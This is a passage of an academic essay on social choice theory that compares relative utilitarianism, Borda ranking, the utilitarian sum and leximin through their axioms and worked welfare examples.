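One way to keep non-comparability is to let the ranking of two options depend on other options. Arrow's independence condition rules this out. He defended it by arguing that if a candidate dies after people have voted, we should cross out the name and count the remaining preferences as before. Many clubs use a points system that violates independence. Suppose two voters rank four candidates A, B, C, D, a third ranks them C, D, A, B, and the places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A wins with 10 points to C's 8. If B is removed and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1, A and C tie on 7, although every voter preferred A to B.

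Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, replies that although a dead candidate, B, can't take office, B's place in voters' rankings may still indicate how strongly they prefer A to C. Sen had been more cautious, because a person may rank several options between two they value almost equally and none between two they value very differently.

Pearce imagines a sympathetic observer who knows only people's rankings and forms probabilities about what each option would be like for each person. If this observer treats people alike and respects unanimous preferences, Arrow's theorem implies that the observer must violate binary independence. Pearce reads the theorem as a warning against throwing away useful information. That seems right for an observer who is willing to guess, but the official Bergson describes was supposed to avoid such guesses. Robbins would also ask where the probabilities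 come from.

Relative utilitarianism, which adds up welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, replaces the guess with a formula. If minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's numbers at their worst and best options, that person's score for x is:

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Any shift or rescaling of one person's numbers leaves these scores unchanged, so the rule satisfies cardinal non-comparability. It also satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave the first axiomatic characterization of the rule in 1999. In the example, y wins. We now add an option w = (4, −12), which is as good as z for Ana and terrible for Ben.

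| Option | Welfare | Ana's score | Ben's score without w | Total without w | Ben's score with w | Total with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 12) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | (3, 8) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 | 5/6 | 3/2 |
| z | (4, 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| w | (4, −12) | 1 | – | – | 0 | 1 |

The winner is now z. Nobody prefers w to z, but adding w stretches Ben's range from 8 to 24, so each unit of his welfare counts for a third of what it did. Moving from y to z used to cost him half a point and now costs him a sixth, while Ana still gains a third. (The same reversal occurs if w was available from the start and Ben's number in it falls from 4 to −12.)

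Arrow objected to relative utilitarianism because he thought that people's tastes for unavailable options should not affect the choice among available ones. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division of bread and wine that gives the wine-lovers more wine and less bread, and then a flood destroys the wine. Arrow would not give the wine-lovers more than an equal share of the bread.

D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that the objection is weaker if the set of options is fixed and already includes the worst outcome imaginable for each person, because adding a bad option then can't widen anyone's scale. But the ranking then depends heavily on what we imagine, and the distance between best and worst is treated as equally important for everyone.

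An example from Pearce shows how the 0-to-1 scale can go wrong when there are few options. Four kindergarten children prefer an option that gives each of them 1,001 toys to choose from instead of 1,000. A fifth child has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under the other option. Pearce uses the case to show that rankings omit vital information, but the 0-to-1 scale omits it too. With only two options, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so relative utilitarianism favours the extra toy by 4 to 1.

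### Ranking by Borda scores

The Borda rule uses even less information. It gives an option one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it, then adds up the points. Without w, Ana gives x, y and z scores of 0, 1 and 2, and Ben gives them 2, 1 and 0, so all three tie on 2 points. The rule uses only the order of each person's options, so they would still tie if Ben's number in y were 11.9 or 4.1. Some methods of training AI systems on people's choices end up ranking answers in much the same way.

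D'Aspremont and Gevers accept that Borda may be a decent voting method but reject it as a way to judge social outcomes. They imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake, where every available division gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest equally between the other two. The shares might be as follows.

| First person | Second person | Third person | Borda total |
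|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 3 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 4 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 5 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 6 |

Divisions that give the first person less rank higher, because each reduction in that person's share makes two people better off and only one worse off. Majority voting gives the same ranking.

D'Aspremont and Gevers think that relative utilitarianism does better here, because rescaling preserves the way each person's welfare levels off as their share grows. But with only these four divisions, it still ranks the last above the first. However quickly welfare levels off, the first division scores 1, because it is the first person's best and the others' worst, and the last scores 2. The rule does better if the options also include giving the whole cake to any one person. Then, if the three people have the same welfare function, their scales cover the same range and the rule agrees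 with the utilitarian sum.

### Whether these rules avoid comparisons

Arrow and Sen presented comparisons of welfare as the way out of the impossibility. Dhillon and Mertens said that their theorem disproved this view, and many social choice theorists now agree that we can drop binary independence instead. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) accepts that the original claim was wrong but defends a revised one, that any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them.

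Relative utilitarianism, for example, uses the fact that y is two-thirds of the way from Ana's worst option to her best, but only halfway from Ben's worst to his best. Applying a separate positive affine transformation to each person's utilities changes neither fraction, so comparing the fractions is meaningful even under cardinal non-comparability. The Borda rule compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. Binary independence rules out both comparisons because they depend on what other options are available. Some rules of fair division compare people's shares of goods, and Baccelli counts these as comparisons of other information too.

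It is also possible to keep independence without a common scale. If welfare is measured in positive numbers with a fixed zero, ranking outcomes by the product of people's welfare satisfies binary independence and allows a separate unit for each person. Baccelli points out that this method still involves comparing people's proportional gains.

Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered the claim that social choice requires comparing something. They doubted that it was very profound, since even picking a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that picking a dictator only compares names, whereas the other rules compare quantities that stay the same however we rewrite the welfare numbers. Baccelli acknowledges that the argument only applies to rules that convert each person's numbers to a standard form, as the 0-to-1 scale does, and then rank two options using only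 their converted numbers. Most familiar rules work this way, but some that rely on market equilibria do not.

Baccelli's claim is convincing as an account of what these rules use, but it doesn't refute Robbins. Baccelli concedes that whether relative utilitarianism compares welfare or something else is a matter of perspective. We can know that Ana is two-thirds of the way up her own scale without knowing whether she is better off than Ben, or whether she would gain more from reaching the top than he would. Relative utilitarianism gives everyone's scale the same length, which is a convention much like the one Robbins found in taxation. Such a convention needs a moral defence. In Pearce's kindergarten example, it counts one more toy for a healthy child as equal to a sick child's life.

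## Utilitarianism and the comparison of gains

Relative utilitarianism has to impose a common unit by convention. Under unit comparability, people's gains are already measured in the same unit, although each person's scale can still be shifted separately. The utilitarian sum is the only social welfare ordering that satisfies unit comparability, weak Pareto and anonymity.

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved this in 1977, using an argument that the mathematician John Milnor published in 1954. The argument uses only subtraction and reordering.

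### Milnor's argument

The lists (1, 12) and (5, 8) both add up to 13, so we need to show that they tie. Ana's smaller number is 1 and Ben's is 8. Subtracting 1 from Ana's number in both lists and 8 from Ben's leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0). Unit comparability allows this because the subtraction only shifts each person's scale. Anonymity then lets us put each list in increasing order, so both become (0, 4). Identical lists tie, and neither step can change the ranking, so the original lists tie too.

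With more people, we may have to repeat the two steps. Here are two lists that add up to 15.

| Step | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 5, 9) | (4, 4, 7) |
| Subtract 1, 4 and 7 | (0, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Reorder | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Reorder | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

If the totals differ, weak Pareto completes the proof. In the running example, x = (1, 12) has a total of 13 and y = (3, 8) has a total of 11. Taking 1 from each person in x gives (0, 11), which has the same total as y and therefore ties with it. Both people are better off in x than in (0, 11), so x is better than y.

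The proof never changes the unit, so shifts alone are enough. It also doesn't need continuity or separability as an assumption. Separability follows from the shifts, since we can raise Cal's number from 5 to 50 in both options without changing the ranking.

### What happens without anonymity

If we keep weak Pareto and unit comparability but drop anonymity, one person's gains may count for more than another's. Each person then has a fixed weight, which can be zero but not negative, and an option with a higher weighted sum is better. The weights can change which option is best. If Ana's welfare counts three times as much as Ben's, the weighted sums for x, y and z are 15, 17 and 16, so y is best. If it counts five times as much, they are 17, 23 and 24, so z is best.

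D'Aspremont and Gevers adapt the proof from a 1954 book by David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick. Because we can shift each person's scale, only changes in welfare matter. For example, if moving from y to x takes 2 from Ana and gives Ben 4, that change must be equally good or bad wherever they start. If two changes are each an improvement, making both is also an improvement. On a graph with Ana's gain on one axis and Ben's on the other, these facts and weak Pareto imply that a straight line through the origin separates the improvements from the changes for the worse. The slope of the line gives the weights. Continuity implies that changes on the line are neither better nor worse, and strong Pareto implies that every weight is positive.

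Arrow's theorem follows from the same result. Suppose Ana's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1. Then y beats x, because Ana's gain of 2 counts as 6 and Ben's loss counts as 4. Under non-comparability, we could multiply Ben's numbers by 10, and his loss would then outweigh her gain. Two positive weights always allow such a reversal, so only one person can have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

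Anonymity excludes unequal weights only once we have expressed everyone's welfare in the same unit. If we triple Ana's numbers by mistake and then add, we get the same ranking as if we had given her a weight of 3. The theorem implies that we should add, but we can't use it to check whether we have the units right.

### Maskin's route

The economist Eric Maskin showed in 1978 that we can allow comparisons of both gains and levels of welfare and still arrive at ranking by the sum of people's welfare. This matters because it may seem strange that we could compare people's gains but not their levels. As Blackorby and Bossert state the result, for three or more people, ranking by the sum is the only ordering that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability and the invariance condition for full cardinal comparability.

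An example with four people shows how these axioms work together. Suppose a rule penalizes inequality and ranks two people at (0, 10) as equally good as the same two at (4, 4). (Continuity and strong Pareto guarantee that some equal level is exactly as good.) Separability lets us ignore the other two people. Full comparability lets us add 10 to all the numbers or double them without changing the ranking, so (10, 20) ties with (14, 14), and (0, 20) ties with (8, 8).

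A rule contradicts itself on the list (0, 10, 10, 20) if it ties (0, 10) with (4, 4) and preserves ties when all the numbers are shifted or doubled. Pairing 0 with 10 and 10 with 20 makes the list tie with (4, 4, 14, 14). Pairing each 4 with a 14 then gives (8, 8, 8, 8), since (4, 14) is (0, 10) shifted up by 4. But pairing 0 with 20 first gives (8, 8, 10, 10), which is better than (8, 8, 8, 8) by strong Pareto. The two results agree only if (0, 10) ties with (5, 5), in which case both are (10, 10, 10, 10). A rule that treats every unequal pair as equally good as two copies of its average ranks lists by their sum, as utilitarianism does.

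### Harsanyi's theorem about lotteries

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum without assuming any invariance condition. He considered lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, and made three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

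John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed expected utility theory in the 1940s. Its main axiom, independence, requires that if one lottery is better than another, it remains better when we combine each with the same chance of a third lottery. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of numbers called utilities. Suppose Ana is indifferent between y and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of z and a one-third chance of x. Then her utility for y is two-thirds of the way from her utility for x to her utility for z. We can choose the zero and the unit of her scale freely, and her ranking of lotteries then determines all her utilities.

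Under the theorem, society's utility for any outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) uses a version in which strong Pareto also applies to lotteries, so the weights can be chosen to be positive.

An example shows why the relation must be linear. Suppose (0, 0) has a social value of 0, (8, 0) has a value of 24, and (0, 4) has a value of 4. A fair coin toss between the last two gives Ana an expected utility of 4 and Ben an expected utility of 2. Society also follows expected utility theory, so the toss is worth the average of 24 and 4, which is 14. A certain outcome with utilities of (4, 2) is just as good as the toss for both Ana and Ben, so it must also be worth 14. This is the value we get if each unit of Ana's utility is worth 3 and each unit of Ben's is worth 1. The product of utilities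 doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives (8, 0) and (0, 4) a value of 0, which makes the toss worth 0, but gives (4, 2) a value of 8.

The assumptions are more restrictive than they look. According to *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, they imply that no good is infinitely more valuable than another, and the theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, which may change when people's utilities change. D'Aspremont and Gevers obtain the unweighted sum by adding anonymity and requiring the same ordering of utility lists for every profile. As before, the sum still requires units of utility that are comparable across people.

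### Whether Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism. Sen objected that it established "only linearity", because the utilities represent preferences between lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Weymark (1991) developed this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and Ana and Ben are both cautious enough to be indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Their utilities could then be the square roots of their welfare, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. Under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, we add up these square roots. Welfare levels of (25, 36) then rank above (0, 100), because 5 + 6 is more than 0 + 10. A utilitarian who adds up welfare itself ranks (0, 100) higher, because 100 is more than 61.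 In this case Harsanyi's rule gives extra weight to the worse off.

Weymark also pointed out that the axioms concern only how people rank lotteries. We could represent Ana's ranking by the cube of her expected utility, since cubing preserves the order. If we did this for everyone, the social ranking would no longer be a linear function of the individual numbers. The linearity therefore depends on a choice of representation that the axioms don't require.

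Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen, but Greaves (2017) offers a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that earlier utilitarians had no exact scale in mind when they talked about well-being. They could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the word didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make the word precise, not confusing utility with some other quantity, and then asking whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. Greaves still accepts that the theorem yields only weighted utilitarianism.

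This defence limits what Harsanyi's theorem can show. In the example above, one person could describe the social ranking as a sum of utilities, 5 + 6, and another as giving priority to the worse off on a welfare scale with values 25 and 36. If neither scale is the correct one, they may be describing the same moral view. The theorem can then rule out priority for the worse off only on the scale that comes from lotteries.

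Fleurbaey and Mongin take up Sen's demand for a definition of welfare that doesn't depend on lotteries. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The ranking of riskless outcomes must then agree with both a sum of welfare and a weighted sum of utilities. If people's welfare levels can vary independently enough of each other, this is possible only if each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

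Their proof does not directly assume that utility measures welfare, but it relies heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. If Ana and Ben are cautious in the way described above, no such extension exists, because the sum of welfare and the sum of square roots rank some outcomes differently. A utilitarian would then have to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions, perhaps by overriding people's caution when they all prefer a safer lottery with a lower expected total. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian theorist would defend rejecting the conditions as irrelevant to utilitarianism, but they acknowledge that people may reject them for other reasons.

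The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi by appealing to measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agrees that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not think it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

### The objection that the sum ignores distribution

Even if we can measure welfare perfectly, the sum does not depend on how it is distributed. It ranks (13, 0) level with (6.5, 6.5), and x = (1, 12) above z = (4, 4). Utilitarians often reply with the argument that Robbins attacked, that equalising incomes tends to raise total welfare. But even if we can compare people's gains, that argument depends on people being alike. Suppose we have £100 to divide between Ana, whose welfare is the square root of her income, and Ben, whose welfare is twice the square root of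 his. The sum is highest if Ana gets £20 and Ben gets £80, which gives them welfare of about 4.5 and 17.9. An equal division would give them about 7.1 and 14.1. Maximising the sum therefore gives Ana less income than Ben, although she would be worse off than him even with equal incomes.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showed that the sum is the only ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and incremental equity. Under incremental equity, taking any amount of welfare from one person and giving it to another leaves the outcome equally good, even if the recipient is already better off. D'Aspremont and Gevers remark that this axiom is not self-evident. Someone who cares about equality will reject it immediately, because it is the claim in dispute.

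The same claim is implicit in the theorem we began with. Suppose someone prefers y = (3, 8) to x = (1, 12) because Ana is badly off. If we add 10 to Ana's numbers, the choice becomes (13, 8) or (11, 12). Ana is no longer badly off compared with Ben, so this person may now prefer x. That change is reasonable if levels can be compared. Unit comparability rules it out because it treats the two choices as the same, leaving out how well off Ana is compared with Ben.

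If it is meaningless to say that Ana is worse off than Ben, egalitarianism is hard to defend, but the theorem assumes, and doesn't prove, that such comparisons are meaningless. If welfare levels can be compared and we choose to ignore them, we have already decided that they don't matter morally. Either way, the theorem is not an independent argument against equality.

Maskin's theorem is harder to dismiss, since it allows us to compare levels. It excludes rules that favour the worse off by other means.

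| Rule | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1, from the worst-off position up | Separability |
| Sum of the square roots of welfare | Invariance for full cardinal comparability |
| Leximin | Continuity |

An egalitarian can reply in each case. Someone who cares about how people fare relative to each other may think that Cal's level matters even when Cal is unaffected, and so reject separability. A defender of the square-root rule could argue that welfare has a meaningful zero. A defender of leximin has to accept that a tiny change in welfare can reverse a ranking.

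In Harsanyi's theorem, the independence axiom excludes a concern for levels. Suppose society prefers y to x because Ana is worse off. We then form two lotteries, each giving an even chance of one of these options and an even chance of a third outcome with utilities (21, 0). The expected utilities are (12, 4) for the lottery with y and (11, 6) for the lottery with x. Ben now has the lower expected utility and loses more from y than Ana gains, but independence still requires society to prefer the lottery with y. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that, once a single ordering of lists applies to all profiles, independence implies the invariance condition for unit comparability. Harsanyi doesn't assume that levels are incomparable, but his assumptions about risk prevent society from responding to them.

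Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, study rules that choose the best options without ranking the rest. They show that the sum and maximin share four axioms: both always choose something, treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy a form of continuity. The two rules differ in how choices should carry over to uncertain situations. Suppose the weather will affect two options, p and q, and sun and rain are equally likely.

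| Option | Sun | Rain | Average | Each person's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| q | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The sum ranks q above p in either weather, and also if we use each person's average. Maximin ranks p above q in either weather, but q above p if we use the averages. If we use each person's worst case instead, both rules rank p above q, so only the sum's ranking changes. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, given the four shared axioms, requiring consistency with averages leaves only the sum, and requiring consistency with worst cases leaves only maximin. The averages may not be the right guide, since they are equal under q even though one person will end up with nothing whatever the weather. Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

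## Maximin, leximin and the comparison of levels

Egalitarians object that the sum of utilities gives a gain the same weight however well off the person receiving it is. Maximin and leximin use only people's levels of well-being, so they need only level comparability. Maximin ranks options by the level of the worst-off position. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off position, and so on.

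In an example from *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010), three people share four items. One allocation gives them welfare levels of (10, 28, 25), while giving everything to the first person results in (40, 0, 25). In ascending order, these are (10, 25, 28) and (0, 25, 40). Maximin and leximin both rank the more even allocation higher because its lowest level is 10 rather than 0, although its total is lower, at 63 instead of 65. The worst-off person is the first in one allocation and the second in the other, because these rules compare positions in the ordering regardless of who holds them.

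### How the two rules differ

The rules disagree only when the lowest numbers are equal.

| Lists | In ascending order | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 9) and (2, 7, 6) | (2, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 7) | Tie | (2, 7, 6) is better |
| (2, 5, 9) and (2, 5, 10) | Unchanged | Tie | (2, 5, 10) is better |
| (2, 5, 9) and (9, 2, 5) | (2, 5, 9) twice | Tie | Tie |

In the middle row, maximin violates strong Pareto because it ignores a gain. It also violates separability. Suppose Cal joins Ana and Ben in the running example and has a welfare of 0 in all three options. Maximin ranked z above y and y above x before Cal joined, but it now treats all three as equally good, even though the choice makes no difference to Cal.

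Leximin satisfies both strong Pareto and separability. It compares two lists of welfare levels at the lowest level that appears more often in one list than in the other, and the list with fewer copies of that level is better. For instance, (2, 5, 6) is better than (2, 2, 9) because it contains one 2 rather than two. Leximin is separable because adding a person who has the same welfare in both options adds one copy of the same level to each list, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

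Leximin has these advantages but, unlike maximin, is not continuous. Any rule that breaks maximin's ties in the way strong Pareto requires is also discontinuous. It ranks (4 + t, 4 + t) above (4, 9) for every t above 0, as maximin does, but has to rank (4, 4) below (4, 9).

Under maximin and leximin, equality has no value in itself. If Ben's welfare falls from 9 to 4 while Ana's stays at 4, the two become equal, but maximin ranks the new outcome no higher than the old one and leximin ranks it lower. D'Aspremont and Gevers contrast this with more extreme egalitarian principles, under which a loss that benefits nobody is an improvement because it narrows the gap.

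### Hammond's equity condition

One argument for leximin starts from conflicts between two people. Suppose one option is better for Ana and another is better for Ben, no one else is affected, and Ana is worse off than Ben under both. Peter Hammond's equity condition requires the option that is better for Ana to be at least as good as the other. In symbols, if u and v give everyone except i and j the same welfare, and vᵢ < uᵢ ≤ uⱼ < vⱼ, then u ≿ v.

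Hammond's condition goes much further than the Pigou–Dalton principle. It favours z = (4, 4) over y = (3, 8), a choice to which Pigou–Dalton does not apply, and would still do so if Ben's number in y were 8,000. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this lack of any limit on the better-off person's loss controversial.

Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only social welfare ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and this equity condition. The theorem assumes neither an invariance condition nor separability. Hammond acknowledged a debt to Steven Strasnick, who reached similar results at about the same time, and Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* gives a closely related derivation.

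The proof for two people is short. Anonymity lets us write both lists in ascending order, as (a, b) and (c, d). If a = c, the list with the higher second number is better by strong Pareto, and the lists tie if the second numbers are also equal. If a > c and b ≥ d, (a, b) is better by strong Pareto.

The remaining case is the conflict in which c < a ≤ b < d. For any number e between c and a, Hammond's condition implies that (e, b) is at least as good as (c, d). By strong Pareto, (a, b) is better than (e, b), so it is also better than (c, d). With z and y, for example, (3.5, 4) is at least as good as (3, 8), and (4, 4) is better than (3.5, 4). In every case the ranking matches leximin's.

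With more than two people, we can break a large conflict into two-person conflicts. Leximin ranks (2, 3, 3) above (1, 9, 9), although moving from the second to the first makes two people lose 6 each and one person gain 1. The table shows how the axioms lead to the same result.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 9, 9) | |
| Ana gains 0.3 and Ben loses 6 | (1.3, 3, 9) | At least as good, by Hammond's condition |
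| Ana gains 0.3 and Cal loses 6 | (1.6, 3, 3) | At least as good, by Hammond's condition |
| Ana gains 0.4 | (2, 3, 3) | Better, by strong Pareto |

The same method works for any two lists in ascending order. At the first position where they differ, we raise the lower number in small steps, one for each person who has to lose, and pair each step with that person's loss. We keep the number below the higher one throughout these steps. After the last loss, only gains are left, and these are an improvement by strong Pareto.

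Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that if welfare functions are unrestricted and binary independence holds, a rule that is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent is equitable, in the same sense, in every case. This applies to leximin and to two weaker ideas of equity that the philosopher Patrick Suppes had proposed. A similar result holds beyond egalitarian rules, since d'Aspremont proves that a rule that adds up welfare whenever a choice affects only two people must add it up however many people the choice affects.

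Hammond's theorem therefore shows how much accepting the equity condition for two people commits us to, but it gives no reason to accept the condition. The condition builds unlimited priority for the worse off into the case for leximin, just as incremental equity built indifference to distribution into the case for the sum.

### What happens if we can compare only levels

A second argument for leximin does not assume unlimited priority. Suppose we judge (4, 5) better than (3, 8) because Ana, who is worse off than Ben in both, gains 1 while Ben loses only 3. Suppose we then compare (3.001, 3.002) with (3, 8,000,000).

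| | Ana in the unequal option | Ana in the more equal option | Ben in the more equal option | Ben in the unequal option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| New case | 3 | 3.001 | 3.002 | 8,000,000 |

In both rows the numbers rise from left to right, so some increasing function turns the first row into the second. Under level comparability, the two cases therefore contain the same information. We chose the more equal option in the original case, so we must choose it in the new one too, even though Ana now gains 0.001 and Ben loses almost eight million. By the same reasoning, favouring the worse-off person in one case commits us to doing so in every case where the levels have the same order.

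We could instead have favoured Ben in the original case, but we would then have to favour the better-off person in every such conflict. A tie is impossible because if (4, 5) tied with (3, 8), then (3.5, 5) would also tie with (3, 8), since the four numbers in each comparison are in the same order. That would make (4, 5) and (3.5, 5) equally good, which violates strong Pareto.

With a third person, we also need separability. A rule that compares the middle positions first, then the lowest and then the highest satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and level comparability. If Cal is at 1 in both options, the middle number is Ana's, so the rule prefers (4, 5, 1) to (3, 8, 1). If Cal is at 10 in both, the middle number is Ben's, so the rule prefers (3, 8, 10) to (4, 5, 10). Separability excludes this rule because Cal's level must not affect the choice when it is the same in both options. Anonymity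 then extends the judgement about Ana and Ben to any other two people.

D'Aspremont and Gevers used this argument in 1977 to show that strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and level comparability leave only leximin and its mirror image, leximax. Leximax compares the best-off positions first, so it picks x = (1, 12) in the running example. We can exclude leximax by adding minimal equity, which requires that, in at least one conflict of the kind described, the option that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good as the other.

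Blackorby and Bossert report that a different set of axioms (anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and level comparability) leaves only maximin and the rules that rank options by the welfare of the person at some other fixed position in the welfare ranking, such as the second worst off.

If gains are incomparable, this is a powerful argument for leximin. We can't then give the worse off extra weight and also limit how much others may lose, because no fact about welfare determines when a loss has reached the limit. But someone who thinks the size of Ben's loss matters will not accept that we can compare only levels. The theorem for leximin leaves out the facts that a utilitarian cares about, just as the theorem for the sum left out those that an egalitarian cares about.

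### Why full comparability doesn't allow a compromise

Full cardinal comparability lets us compare both utility levels and utility differences. At the end of their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers suggested finding out which rules it permits. In *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, Deschamps and Gevers (1978) showed that, for three or more people, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and the invariance condition for full cardinal comparability leave only leximin, leximax and rules of utilitarian type. This excludes many rules between the sum and leximin that we might have expected full cardinal comparability to permit.

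A rule of utilitarian type always ranks a larger total above a smaller one, but it may break ties between equal totals. For example, a rule that breaks ties by leximin would rank (5, 6) above (3, 8), because both add up to 11 and the lowest number is higher in (5, 6).

The full proof is long, but a simple case shows why a compromise fails. Suppose a gain of 1 to a worse-off person balances a loss of 2 to a better-off person. Ana, Ben and Cal start at (0, 10, 20).

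1. If Ben gains 2 and Cal loses 4, we get (0, 12, 16), which is equally good.
2. If Ana then gains 1 and Ben loses 2, we get (1, 10, 16), which is also equally good.
3. Ben is back at 10, so separability lets us compare the first list with the last by looking only at Ana and Cal. Ana has gained 1, so Cal should have lost 2 and be at 18.

Both (1, 10, 16) and (1, 10, 18) would therefore be as good as the starting point, which violates strong Pareto. A rate of 2 between neighbouring positions becomes a rate of 4 when someone is in between, so the rate has to equal its own square to avoid the contradiction. A rate of 1 does, and it gives the sum. The extremes also avoid the contradiction. There, a gain to the worse-off person justifies any loss to the better-off person, as in leximin, or no loss at all, as in leximax.

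With only two people, nobody is in between, so compromises are possible. For example, doubling the lower number and adding the higher one satisfies all four axioms. This rule gives 14 for x, 14 for y and 12 for z. Rank-weighted sums extend it to larger groups, but they violate separability.

Different changes to the axioms select different rules.

| Change to the four axioms | Rules that remain |
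|---|---|
| Add minimal equity | Leximin and rules of utilitarian type |
| Add continuity | The sum |
| Replace full comparability with unit comparability | The sum |
| Replace full comparability with level comparability, and add minimal equity | Leximin |

D'Aspremont and Gevers strengthen the result in the last row. Suppose we can also rank all differences in welfare, within and between people, by size, but can't say how many times larger one is than another. With minimal equity, leximin is still the only rule left. Like the order of gains and losses, this fuller ordering isn't enough to rank outcomes by their sum. The sum ranks (4, 4, 4) above (1, 2, 8.5) but below (1, 2, 10), although changing 8.5 to 10 leaves all the differences in the same order of size.

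We can also select the rules of utilitarian type without assuming continuity. Leximin and leximax treat two lists as equally good only if one is a reordering of the other. Suppose Ana is worse off than Ben in both options, and we judge that her gain from one option exactly balances his loss. The two lists can't be reorderings of each other, so this judgement rules out both leximin and leximax. If we accept the four axioms, one such judgement commits us to comparing totals everywhere. Someone who thinks Ana's gain should count for more, but not infinitely more, must reject one of the axioms.

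### Whether a tiny gain can outweigh any loss

The most common objection to leximin is that it gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Suppose Ana has a welfare of 1 and a million other people have 100 each. Leximin ranks this below an outcome in which everyone has 1.01, even though Ana gains only 0.01 and each of the others loses 98.99.

D'Aspremont and Gevers wrote in 1977 that leximin is most clearly extreme when the worst-off person's interests conflict with everyone else's. They compared this to Arrow's theorem, with a dictatorial rank in place of a dictatorial person. They also called some of Harsanyi's counterexamples cogent, but allowed that people may still find priority for the worse off appealing.

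A defender can reply that the objection assumes a comparison of gains. If we can compare only levels, it is meaningless to call Ana's gain tiny. We could replace 1.01 with 99 and leave 1 and 100 unchanged, since this preserves the order of the numbers. Ana would then gain 98 and everyone else would lose 1, and leximin's choice would look reasonable instead of extreme. I think this reply succeeds against examples that rely only on the size of the numbers. It is less convincing when an example describes what happens to people. Most of us are confident that relieving one person's mild headache is a smaller change than blinding someone else, even if we can't assign a number to either.

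The reply also doesn't address the number of people who lose, because rewriting the welfare numbers still leaves one person gaining and a million losing. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention the complaints that leximin disregards how many people lose and how much they lose on average.

Another defence is to consider the losers one at a time. In the example, each of them ends up as well off as Ana, who would otherwise have been far worse off than any of them. None of them can therefore reject the change by pointing to a position worse than hers. This explains why priority for the worse off seems fair between two people, but not why a million complaints should count for no more than one. Anyone who thinks they should count for more has a reason to reject Hammond's condition, since the chain of two-person steps leads to this result.

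The economist Bertil Tungodden showed in 1999 that some natural ways of restricting this priority to people who are seriously deprived fail to limit it. Suppose the worse-off person has priority only if their welfare, in at least one of the two options, is below a tenth of the average. Neither Ana nor Ben is deprived in y = (3, 8) or z = (4, 4), so the restricted principle appears to leave this choice open. But in a third list, (3.5, 1000), the average is about 502, so Ana counts as deprived and the principle makes z at least as good as this list. Strong Pareto ranks (3.5, 1000) above y. By transitivity, z is better than y, as it is under leximin.

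Lowering the line to a thousandth of the average wouldn't help, because we could make Ben even richer in the third list. As d'Aspremont and Gevers report, Tungodden's theorem holds for any positive fraction of the average, but fails if the line depends on the median instead. So we can limit priority, but we have to choose the limit carefully.

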